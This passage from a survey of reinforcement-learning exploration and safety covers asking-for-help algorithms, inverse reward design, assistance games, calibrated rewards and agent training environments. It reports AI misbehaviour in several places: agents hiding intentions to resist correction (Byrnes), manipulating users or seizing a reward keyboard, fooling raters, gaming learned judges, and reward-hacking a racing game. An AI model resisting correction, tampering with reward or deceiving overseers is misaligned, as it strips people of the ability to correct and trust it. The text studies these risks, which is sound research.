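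At the other extreme, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) removed the game's reward. In one run shown in the paper, on the easier version, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. But the part of the system that assessed the agent's influence received only the inventory, so the designers had already chosen which parts of the game were worth controlling.

### Language models that settle on one method

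Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, so they are less likely than the gate robot to earn nothing at all. They can lose variety instead. Developers often train them on mathematics or programming problems by letting them produce several answers and having a program reward the correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 60% of attempts and by method B in 30%, and fails in the other 10%. Both methods earn 1, so the average reward is 0.9. In the simplest policy-gradient model, each option has an adjustable score, and the score changes in proportion to

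$$\text{probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward}).$$

A's score rises by 0.06 and B's by 0.03. Although both are correct, A's lead grows, as the most common character's did in Barzdukas and colleagues' models. This does no harm here, but B may be the only method that works on another problem.

An ordinary test can fail to reveal the loss. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems in 20% of its attempts before training, and afterward always solves 60 of them and never the other 40. Its score rises from 20 to 60 with one attempt per problem, but falls from about 99 to 60 with twenty. Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with a single attempt, but the models they started from solved more problems when both had many attempts.

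One remedy is to reward the best of *k* attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, the objective becomes $1-(1-p)^k$, and the benefit of a small increase in *p* is proportional to $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With eight attempts, this factor is about 3.8 when the model succeeds 10% of the time and almost zero when it succeeds 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. LaMer's gains also came mainly when the model had several attempts.

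Another remedy is a bonus for unusual answers. Runpeng Dai and colleagues' CDE (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), from 2025, uses perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability:

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

A bonus for perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds its own answer, reportedly added about three points over ordinary training on AIME, a mathematics competition. CoVo combines perplexity with a reward for consistency between lines of reasoning. Both methods can help a model move beyond its usual approach. But an answer may be unusual only in its phrasing, in which case the bonus rewards something close to noise.

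### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas and colleagues object to using the word "curiosity" for raising the randomness of a language model's choices, drawing many answers from it or searching a tree of them. A language model in use is a fixed function that maps the preceding text to probabilities for the next word. These methods change how one samples from that function, but they do not improve the model's picture of the world it is acting in.

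They illustrate the difference with an agent that investigates a new material. It could generate many varied hypotheses, test them in arbitrary order and add the failures to its notes. Alternatively, it could work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, run the experiment on which they disagree most, and revise its hypotheses. They reserve "curious" for a system that meets four conditions:

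1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement survives when the model's context is cleared.

An open-ended curious agent must also choose for itself what to investigate. Perplexity bonuses fail the first condition because they are based on the model's output, not the environment's response. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that stores useful programs for later, learns from its surroundings but doesn't score predictions or choose actions to improve them. WorldLLM meets all four conditions without changing the model's weights. SENSEI also meets all four, by training a model of its environment and seeking out what that model is unsure about. People still set the limits of what each of them investigates.

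A language model's predictions improve with each observation added to its context, and some researchers regard this learning as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it may satisfy the first two conditions, but they maintain that the model still picks its actions to finish the task and loses the improvement along with the context. They cite a 2026 experiment that trained a policy to seek whatever most improved such a learner's predictions. The training worked only when the policy's actions left the environment unchanged, a condition that most work doesn't meet.

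The distinction is useful, but the paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that an agent meeting the conditions would get more done. Varied sampling may be enough when attempts take few resources and a program can check the answers. Choosing informative actions matters more when each experiment takes a week, or when the calendar assistant can bother a client only once.

### Thirty hours on an island

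In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested what a language-model agent does without a task. They put Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding assistant Claude Code, in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent saw the island as text and could walk, jump, carry, place and throw. A program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour the researchers restored the island and cleared the agent's context, but the agent kept the notes and programs it had written. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there.

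The agents built towers, drew pictures with cubes, played a kind of basketball and ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block thrown in mid-jump went unusually high and proposed that the agent's speed was added to the block's. If so, a throw during the fall should go lower than one from the ground. It tried this, and the block peaked at 8.07 units instead of 8.77. Six agents found the mid-jump throw, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed.

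The researchers then gave these agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had the same model and setup but empty notes.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two (most: 16) | 2 of 13 built more than two (most: 6) |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
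| Throw a block onto the peak from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The model's weights were identical, so the difference had to come from the notes. To confirm this, the researchers erased single facts from three agents' notes and ran each version five times per goal. One agent lost its notes on how a hard throw of the rock creates extra cubes. It then built an average of two towers instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent lost its notes on jumping before a throw and took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the peak.

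The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, advised itself not to waste time on it, and never stepped onto a raised platform. Another noted that it had to throw blocks into place to build a tower, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased that note. A third agent celebrated 50 juggling catches in a row, but cancelled the record after noticing that they had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than one proper throw takes to come down.

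The main runs included a file that described the agent as curious and easily bored, but the behaviour seems to depend more on the model than on this description. Five agents without the file, and with a shorter prompt, took up about the same range of activities. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the file and did much less. However, five runs per condition is a small number.

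The study shows that free exploration beats no experience, but not that it beats instruction, because no agents spent 30 hours practising set tasks for comparison. Some of the advantage may just be familiarity with the controls. The island agents clearly meet the fourth of Amayuelas and colleagues' conditions, because their knowledge survived every reset and disappeared when the researchers erased it. Amayuelas and colleagues' test for the third is whether an agent prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and nobody tried that on the island.

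### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Games let agents recover from their mistakes. When one of the island agents threw the ring into the sea, it got the ring back at the next hourly reset. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that finished the game in just over 27 hours and died 605 times, about once every three minutes. A warehouse robot that falls down a lift shaft can't start again in the same way.

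Suppose the robot comes to two identical doors. One leads to the dock, where it will earn 1 point at each of the next *T* steps. The other opens onto the shaft, where it will earn nothing ever again. In building 1 the left door is safe, and in building 2 the right door is. If the robot picks the left door with probability *q*, its expected regret is (1 − *q*)*T* in building 1 and *qT* in building 2. These add up to *T*, so in at least one building the regret is *T*/2 or more, whatever *q* is. If the robot refuses both doors, it earns nothing and its regret is *T* in both buildings. This is the "heaven and hell" problem again, an example from Marcus Hutter's work on universal artificial intelligence. The robot can't avoid the risk by collecting more data first, because the only way to learn which door is safe is to open one. An exploration bonus doesn't help either, even though opening a door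 would give the robot a full bit of information.

A supervisor who knows the building can remove the problem by answering one question. The harder case is a robot that meets new dangers every day and cannot ask about all of them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff $\mu_t$ in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and maximise the product

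$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t,$$

which is the chance of surviving them all. A product is much less forgiving than an average. A robot that takes a 1% risk every day has a 37% chance of lasting 100 days and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000.

The first result, a negative one, is that in general any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. For example, if each day's danger is unrelated to the previous day's, the agent can't use earlier answers to avoid new dangers.

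The second result is positive, but it requires that the supervisor's rule be learnable, meaning that an ordinary learner could pick it up in a setting without catastrophes. In that case, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero over time. Suppose, for example, that a robot operates a lift without knowing its weight limit. Loads between 0 and 100 kilograms arrive at random, one a day, and the supervisor allows only those under 50. The robot remembers the heaviest load the supervisor has approved and the lightest one refused. If these are 46 and 53 kilograms, it sends anything lighter than 46, refuses anything heavier than 53, and asks only about loads in between. On average it asks about 9 questions in the first 100 days and about 5 more in the next 900, and it never overloads the lift. However, if an opponent chose each load to fall inside the remaining gap,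 the robot would have to ask every day.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in environments where some moves cannot be undone. Its agent mostly follows a default algorithm that would work well if catastrophe were impossible, and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof goes through four problems of increasing difficulty:

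1. Ordinary online learning, in which the learner gets feedback every round and no mistake is fatal.
2. The same problem with feedback only when the learner asks.
3. A problem where catastrophe is possible and avoiding it is the only goal.
4. A problem where the agent must also maximise reward.

The paper proves, without modifying the algorithm, that an algorithm that guarantees safety across the whole range of environments also earns high reward. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that never leaves its charger, which avoids the lift shaft but delivers nothing. Standing still is fatal in some of those environments, so the robot's safety is not guaranteed across the whole range.

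The theorem assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, so it needs a sound measure of similarity. The lift robot could judge similarity by weight because the danger depended on weight. If the danger depended instead on a worn cable that its sensors did not register, the robot would treat a 20-kilogram load as familiar and would not ask for help. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had this problem, since it apparently did not represent the coin at all. The guarantee also needs an available supervisor who gives good answers.

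Most exploration bonuses reward an agent for approaching whatever is unfamiliar, while the asking rule requires it to stop there. Designers can use both if they apply the bonus only in a simulator or a sandbox and the asking rule wherever mistakes are permanent. Cloos and colleagues likewise recommend contained worlds for play and say a robot should not improvise in a factory. But even after the bonus is gone, a robot trained with it keeps the habits it learned. The warehouse designers should therefore reduce β to zero well before training ends, then check in the simulator that the robot still stops in front of an unmarked door.

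## Training when the reward is uncertain

The warehouse designers want their robot to stop at an unmarked door, but their reward may not cover doors at all. Unlike the score in Go, a reward for warehouse work is only a proxy for a longer list of things the designers want, and they write it with particular situations in mind. The reward hypothesis holds that some reward would express everything they want exactly, but even if that is true, they may have written a different one. The robot could therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what they want.

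### Inferring the goal from the written reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she never thinks to penalise it. When the robot meets lava on a new map, it follows her reward literally and drives straight through.

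Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly. Let φ count the squares of each terrain on a route, and let *w* list what each terrain is really worth, so that a route is worth *w*·φ. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$, which lead to average counts $\tilde\phi$ on the training maps. The probability that *w* is the true reward is then

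$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where β is how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be, and *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. In practice the robot does the following:

1. It works out which routes Alice's reward produces on the training maps.
2. For each candidate true reward, it compares those routes with the ones that other written rewards would have produced.
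3. It raises the probability of candidates for which Alice's reward was a good choice.
4. It plans on the new map, taking account of what is still uncertain.

A candidate reward function that prefers grass to dirt becomes less likely, because Alice's reward would have been a poor way to get that behavior. Candidates that differ only about lava keep their original odds relative to each other, because no training route crosses lava.

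Suppose the target is worth 10 and each dirt square takes away 1. A lava square might be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability.

| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 2 dirt, 2 lava | −12 | 8 | 28 | **8** | −12 |
| Long: 8 dirt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidate reward functions still crosses the lava, because this is the same as planning with a single averaged reward function and ignores the uncertainty the robot has inferred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample candidate reward functions and plan for the worst of them, which makes the robot take the longer route around the lava.

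In the paper's experiments on small grid maps, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. The same was true in a harder version where the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The other robot did worse because it had to infer the true reward from routes planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw numbers, which was harder.

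Planning for the worst reward requires the candidate rewards to share a common zero, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. Adding 100 to every route under one candidate doesn't change how the routes rank under that candidate, but it can stop that candidate from ever being the worst case. In a preliminary comparison, giving the average training route a value of zero under every candidate worked best.

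The robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold on the new map that Alice had never mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will need to ask her about such things. The method fails if no candidate comes close to the true reward, and it assumes that Alice's mistakes are not systematic.

Designers can reduce the uncertainty by supplying more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers write a separate reward for each of several environments. The method then treats each reward as an observation of the same true reward. This reduced the designers' work and led to better results overall. The warehouse designers could write one reward for dry shifts and another for wet ones, without finding a single formula that suits both.

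### Assistance games

Alice writes her reward once and then leaves the robot to it. In an assistance game she stays, and the robot learns what she wants while they work. The game has two players, a human and an assistant, who share a reward that depends on a hidden variable θ. Here θ stands for the human's goal, which only the human can see. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the objective as

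$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the human and the assistant.

This objective can make asking a question worthwhile. Say the calendar assistant is 60% sure that a client meeting should be in the morning. Booking the right slot earns 1, booking the wrong one loses 1, and interrupting the user loses 0.1. Booking at once earns 0.2 on average, while asking first earns 0.9. Developers usually train assistants on people's ratings of single responses, which discourages clarifying questions and can reward an assistant for fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by merely looking helpful, because the reward depends on the user's actual goal.

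Until recently, researchers had solved such games only when there were about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps build a house from a blueprint that only the human player can see. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 point each time either does so incorrectly.

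PPO did badly at this. Early in training, the clearest pattern in its rewards was that placing blocks usually lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. It adapts AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching through possible futures. That search requires the next state and the reward, which here both depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero's network therefore learns to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the search uses those predictions.

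The researchers first tested the assistants with a simulated human, on houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO earned reward only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the human from building to place the blocks itself.

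Real players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. When the assistant built walls too high and a player broke one or two of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. The study did not include an assistant trained on human ratings, which is the usual method, so it doesn't show that assistance games work better.

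A common objection is that all this depends on an accurate model of the human. Suppose the calendar assistant assumes that users almost never make mistakes, so that a user who wants Fridays free declines 99% of Friday invitations and one who doesn't mind Fridays declines 1%. Starting from even odds, a single refusal makes it 99% sure that the user wants Fridays free. If busy users who don't mind Fridays actually decline 30% of invitations, it should be only 77% sure. Because it is overconfident, the assistant will stop offering Fridays without asking the user.

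Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human. The table shows three of them next to real players. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted what real players did when building alone.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect player (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
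| Imitation plus search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Imitation plus search came closest to real players overall and produced the best assistants. Most assistants still helped when paired with models they had not trained with, so in this game a somewhat wrong model reduced the benefit but didn't usually remove it. Such errors could matter more in an office, where requests are harder to interpret than blocks.

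The Minecraft experiment also had an exact blueprint for scoring each block. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose simulating the user with one model and having another judge whether the assistant completed the user's task. The judge would be another form of written reward. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from a British government institute, describes learned judges of this kind as inherently imperfect and open to gaming, so using one would not remove the uncertainty about the goal.

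### Planning for the worst plausible reward

An agent that can't work out the goal can still be careful. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that keeps a probability for each of many world-models. A world-model here predicts rewards as well as observations, so the agent can be unsure about both. It ranks the models from most to least probable and takes them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share β. It then follows the policy

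$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has taken and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, and only the third predicts that stacking crates near the sprinklers will ruin the stock. With β at 95%, the agent includes only the first two models and may stack the crates there. With β at 98%, it also includes the third and keeps the crates away from the sprinklers.

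Such an agent would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, for example a human operator. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

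They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of asking the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove a safety guarantee about any event that has never happened, as long as detecting the event is not too complex for the agent's models. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

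where $w_E$ is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience can count against this model relative to the true one until the event happens. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays in the set, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero.

The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but β may have to be extremely high. If $w_E$ is 0.001, a β of 99.999% gives a guarantee of 99%, while a β of 99% gives no guarantee. The theorem also covers good events, so a very pessimistic robot would leave the first delivery to a new bay to its mentor. The true environment must be among the models, and an exact version of the agent would need too much computation unless the set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter can't say how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

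Matching the mentor's performance is the minimum, and the agent can do better. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

Pessimism might also stop an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types the reward at a keyboard. One model predicts that the reward is whatever is typed, and another that it is the operator's satisfaction. Both fit the data so far. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that includes both models would leave the keyboard alone, because the second model predicts a low reward for taking it over. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and don't claim that it is conclusive.

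### Grading that makes guessing pay

Asking a mentor only helps if the agent can tell when it is unsure, and the usual grading of language models doesn't reward them for expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess whenever *p* is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine, including a test of software repairs, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

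Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An agent that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.2 and should answer. Stating the threshold matters, because without it a cautious model and a bold one would each win under different penalties, while a model that knows the threshold can adjust.

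The same idea works in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a language model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and rewarded it with

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². A model that is 60% sure earns 0.36 on average by saying so and 0.2 by claiming certainty. And since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

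Some honest scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, the same model would receive an average reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. It could raise its reward to 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions about sets of paragraphs. Some of the sets lacked facts needed for the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets.

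| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone made the model more overconfident on unfamiliar questions. The extra term reversed this and had almost no effect on accuracy. In mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. But the error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and those are the questions where an agent most needs well-calibrated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

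The method needs an answer key, which the calendar assistant doesn't have. The confidence is also only about what the grader checks. A coding agent could be perfectly calibrated about whether its code will pass the tests and have no idea whether anyone wanted the feature. Calibration doesn't reveal a proxy goal that an agent has learned despite a correct reward, either.

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at certain settings. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor.

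Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, so it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score 43. A more cautious model that answered 65% correctly and gave wrong answers to only 4% of the remaining questions would score 64 under the first rule and 61 under the second. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

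Scores have still risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current version has also dropped questions that had become too easy.

### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user asks for help getting fit, for example, the reward might depend on measurements of the user's health. The user's feedback would then adjust the reward, so nobody would have to write it correctly at the start.

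Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents are coming but argues that this plan doesn't solve the alignment problem. He interprets it as two learning systems, one inside the other. The main agent maximises a weighted sum of measurements, such as body mass index or company profits, and a smaller system sets the weights according to whether the user presses "good" or "bad". Byrnes's central objection is that choosing cleverly among the available weightings doesn't help if all of them would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible. For instance, an agent that maximised fitness measurements might force the user to exercise. If the reward were the user's approval, the agent could get more reward by pressuring or manipulating the user.

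Silver and Sutton's approach of changing the reward and retraining when an agent misbehaves has worked so far. Designers can use it to fix problems like the well-known case of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points. Byrnes accepts this but thinks the approach will fail once an agent plans well enough to see that its designers might correct it. The agent could then treat correction as an obstacle and hide its intentions. Limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

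Some readers replied that developers may have to stop agents from exploiting their rewards anyway, since an agent that cheats isn't much use, and that this work would produce the tools Byrnes says are missing. Others answered that developers will fix the cheating they can see, but the fixes will work only in the situations they have tested. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because human brains also learn from reward and some ambitious people are kind, but he says nobody yet knows how to write it.

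No experiment can settle this yet, because the argument is about agents that can foresee and prevent their own correction. An assistance game would avoid part of the problem by treating the user's approval as evidence about a hidden goal, so an agent could not earn reward just by extracting approval. This would work only if the agent's model of the user accounts for approval given under pressure. The calendar assistant's designers can reasonably adjust its reward whenever users complain, as long as the assistant cannot delete the complaints.

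## Building environments for language-model agents

Before the calendar assistant has any users who could complain, it needs somewhere to practise. Developers increasingly train such agents in executable environments, where a language model acts by calling tools and a program called a checker scores the result. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes one made for almost exactly this job. The company's Calendar Gym simulates an office calendar, with more than 25 tools for looking up events, creating them and changing who has access. A run goes like this:

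1. The environment loads a fresh copy of its database, and the model receives a request, such as giving Alice access to Bob's project calendar.
2. The model writes a tool call. The environment carries it out and returns the result or an error.
3. The model keeps calling tools until it finishes or runs out of steps.
4. The checker queries the database. Here it passes the run if exactly one entry makes Alice a writer or owner of that calendar.

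Frameworks such as OpenEnv (used by Calendar Gym) and *GEM* standardise the commands for starting a run and taking an action, so the same training program can work with a calendar or a game of Wordle.

Many developers turn the scores into learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each score $r_i$ with the others in the group:

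$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

Each of these environments is a small fixed game. Its developers wrote the rules and the checker before training, and every run starts with a clean database. Developers hope that training on enough of these games will prepare an agent for open-ended office work.

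Even in an environment as small as Calendar Gym, agents did much worse when the same tasks used ordinary descriptions instead of explicit calendar identifiers. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), written by OpenEnv's maintainers, reports that success fell from about 90% to about 40%. Turing's original figures, 89% and 41%, are for the request about Alice and Bob. Some agents picked the first calendar that seemed to match, and others invented an identifier. Of 500 failed tool calls, 51% used the right tool with the wrong arguments, and 23% used the wrong tool.

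### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

Developers who want more practice for an agent can multiply several different things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, sort them into three kinds, which look like this for the calendar assistant:

| Kind | What the designers add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory scaling | Attempts at the same tasks | 10,000 more tries at booking one client meeting |
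| Task scaling | Goals, constraints or starting conditions under the same rules | Requests to cancel or share, and requests in users' own words |
| Environment scaling | Sets of rules | Versions that email guests when an event moves, and versions that don't |

A new program does not always mean new rules. Two calendars might store their data differently and behave identically. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare environments *E* and *E′* by what an agent could notice:

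$$d_{\text{beh}}(E,E') = \sup_{\pi\in\Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\; P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\big).$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over *H* steps, Π is a set of policies used as probes, and *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula gives the largest difference that any probe produces between the distributions of records from the two environments. If that difference is zero, the agent cannot tell the environments apart with those probes.

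Suppose moving an event emails the guests in one version of the calendar but not in the other. A probe that only creates events produces the same records in both. A probe that moves an event and then reads the replies can reveal the difference if a reply arrives within *H* steps. If the assistant never sees replies and the checker ignores them, the distance is zero, even though one version emailed the guests. The test therefore identifies differences that an agent could learn from, but it may miss some that its user cares about.

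The calendar and its tools stayed the same, so by this definition the gap between 90% and 40% did not come from a change in rules. The direct remedy would be to add more tasks worded the way users word them. The new calendar software arriving on Wednesday may change the rules, because it may change both the tools and what they do.

An average success rate can hide how badly an agent copes with such changes. If the assistant succeeds on 80% of tasks in its training calendar, 95% in a second calendar and 65% in a third, its average across the two new calendars is still 80%. Zhang and colleagues propose averaging the absolute differences from the training calendar's success rate instead, which gives 15 points here.

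Their paper presents an argument without experiments. They concede that a few carefully made environments may be worth more than many generated ones, that more tasks may be enough for an agent whose tools never change, and that an agent that practises in artificial offices may learn their quirks. Their narrower claim is that an agent that must cope with new rules needs practice at coping with new rules. Even designers who know which office they are building for could generate variants of it, though it is harder to establish whether those variants would resemble real offices. In their survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found established methods for checking that generated environments are correct, but much less work on measuring their diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world.

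### A model that writes its own games

Writing environments by hand is slow, and an agent may exhaust a fixed pool of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had a language model write new ones throughout its own training. The same model alternates between two roles, designer and player:

1. The designer reads a document from a collection of mathematics and science texts, along with earlier games that the player found hard.
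2. It writes a new game as a Python program, and a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer.
3. The player attempts the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
4. Both roles learn from the results, and the cycle starts again.

The player's average with the hint minus its average without it is an estimate of regret. The hinted player replaces the second agent that PAIRED needed. In one game, the player averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the estimate was 0.35. Regret determines 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the player wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts.

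The researchers compared SPADE with two fixed pools of environments. The same model had written one pool in advance, and people had designed the 400 environments in the other, RLVE. The table gives average scores on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Pool it wrote in advance | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
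| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Other groups built all eight tests, so the gains did carry over, but unevenly. Four sets of procedurally generated puzzles account for about four-fifths of the largest model's improvement, while its competition mathematics scores rose by only about one point. The tests also consist of questions, with no environment to act in.

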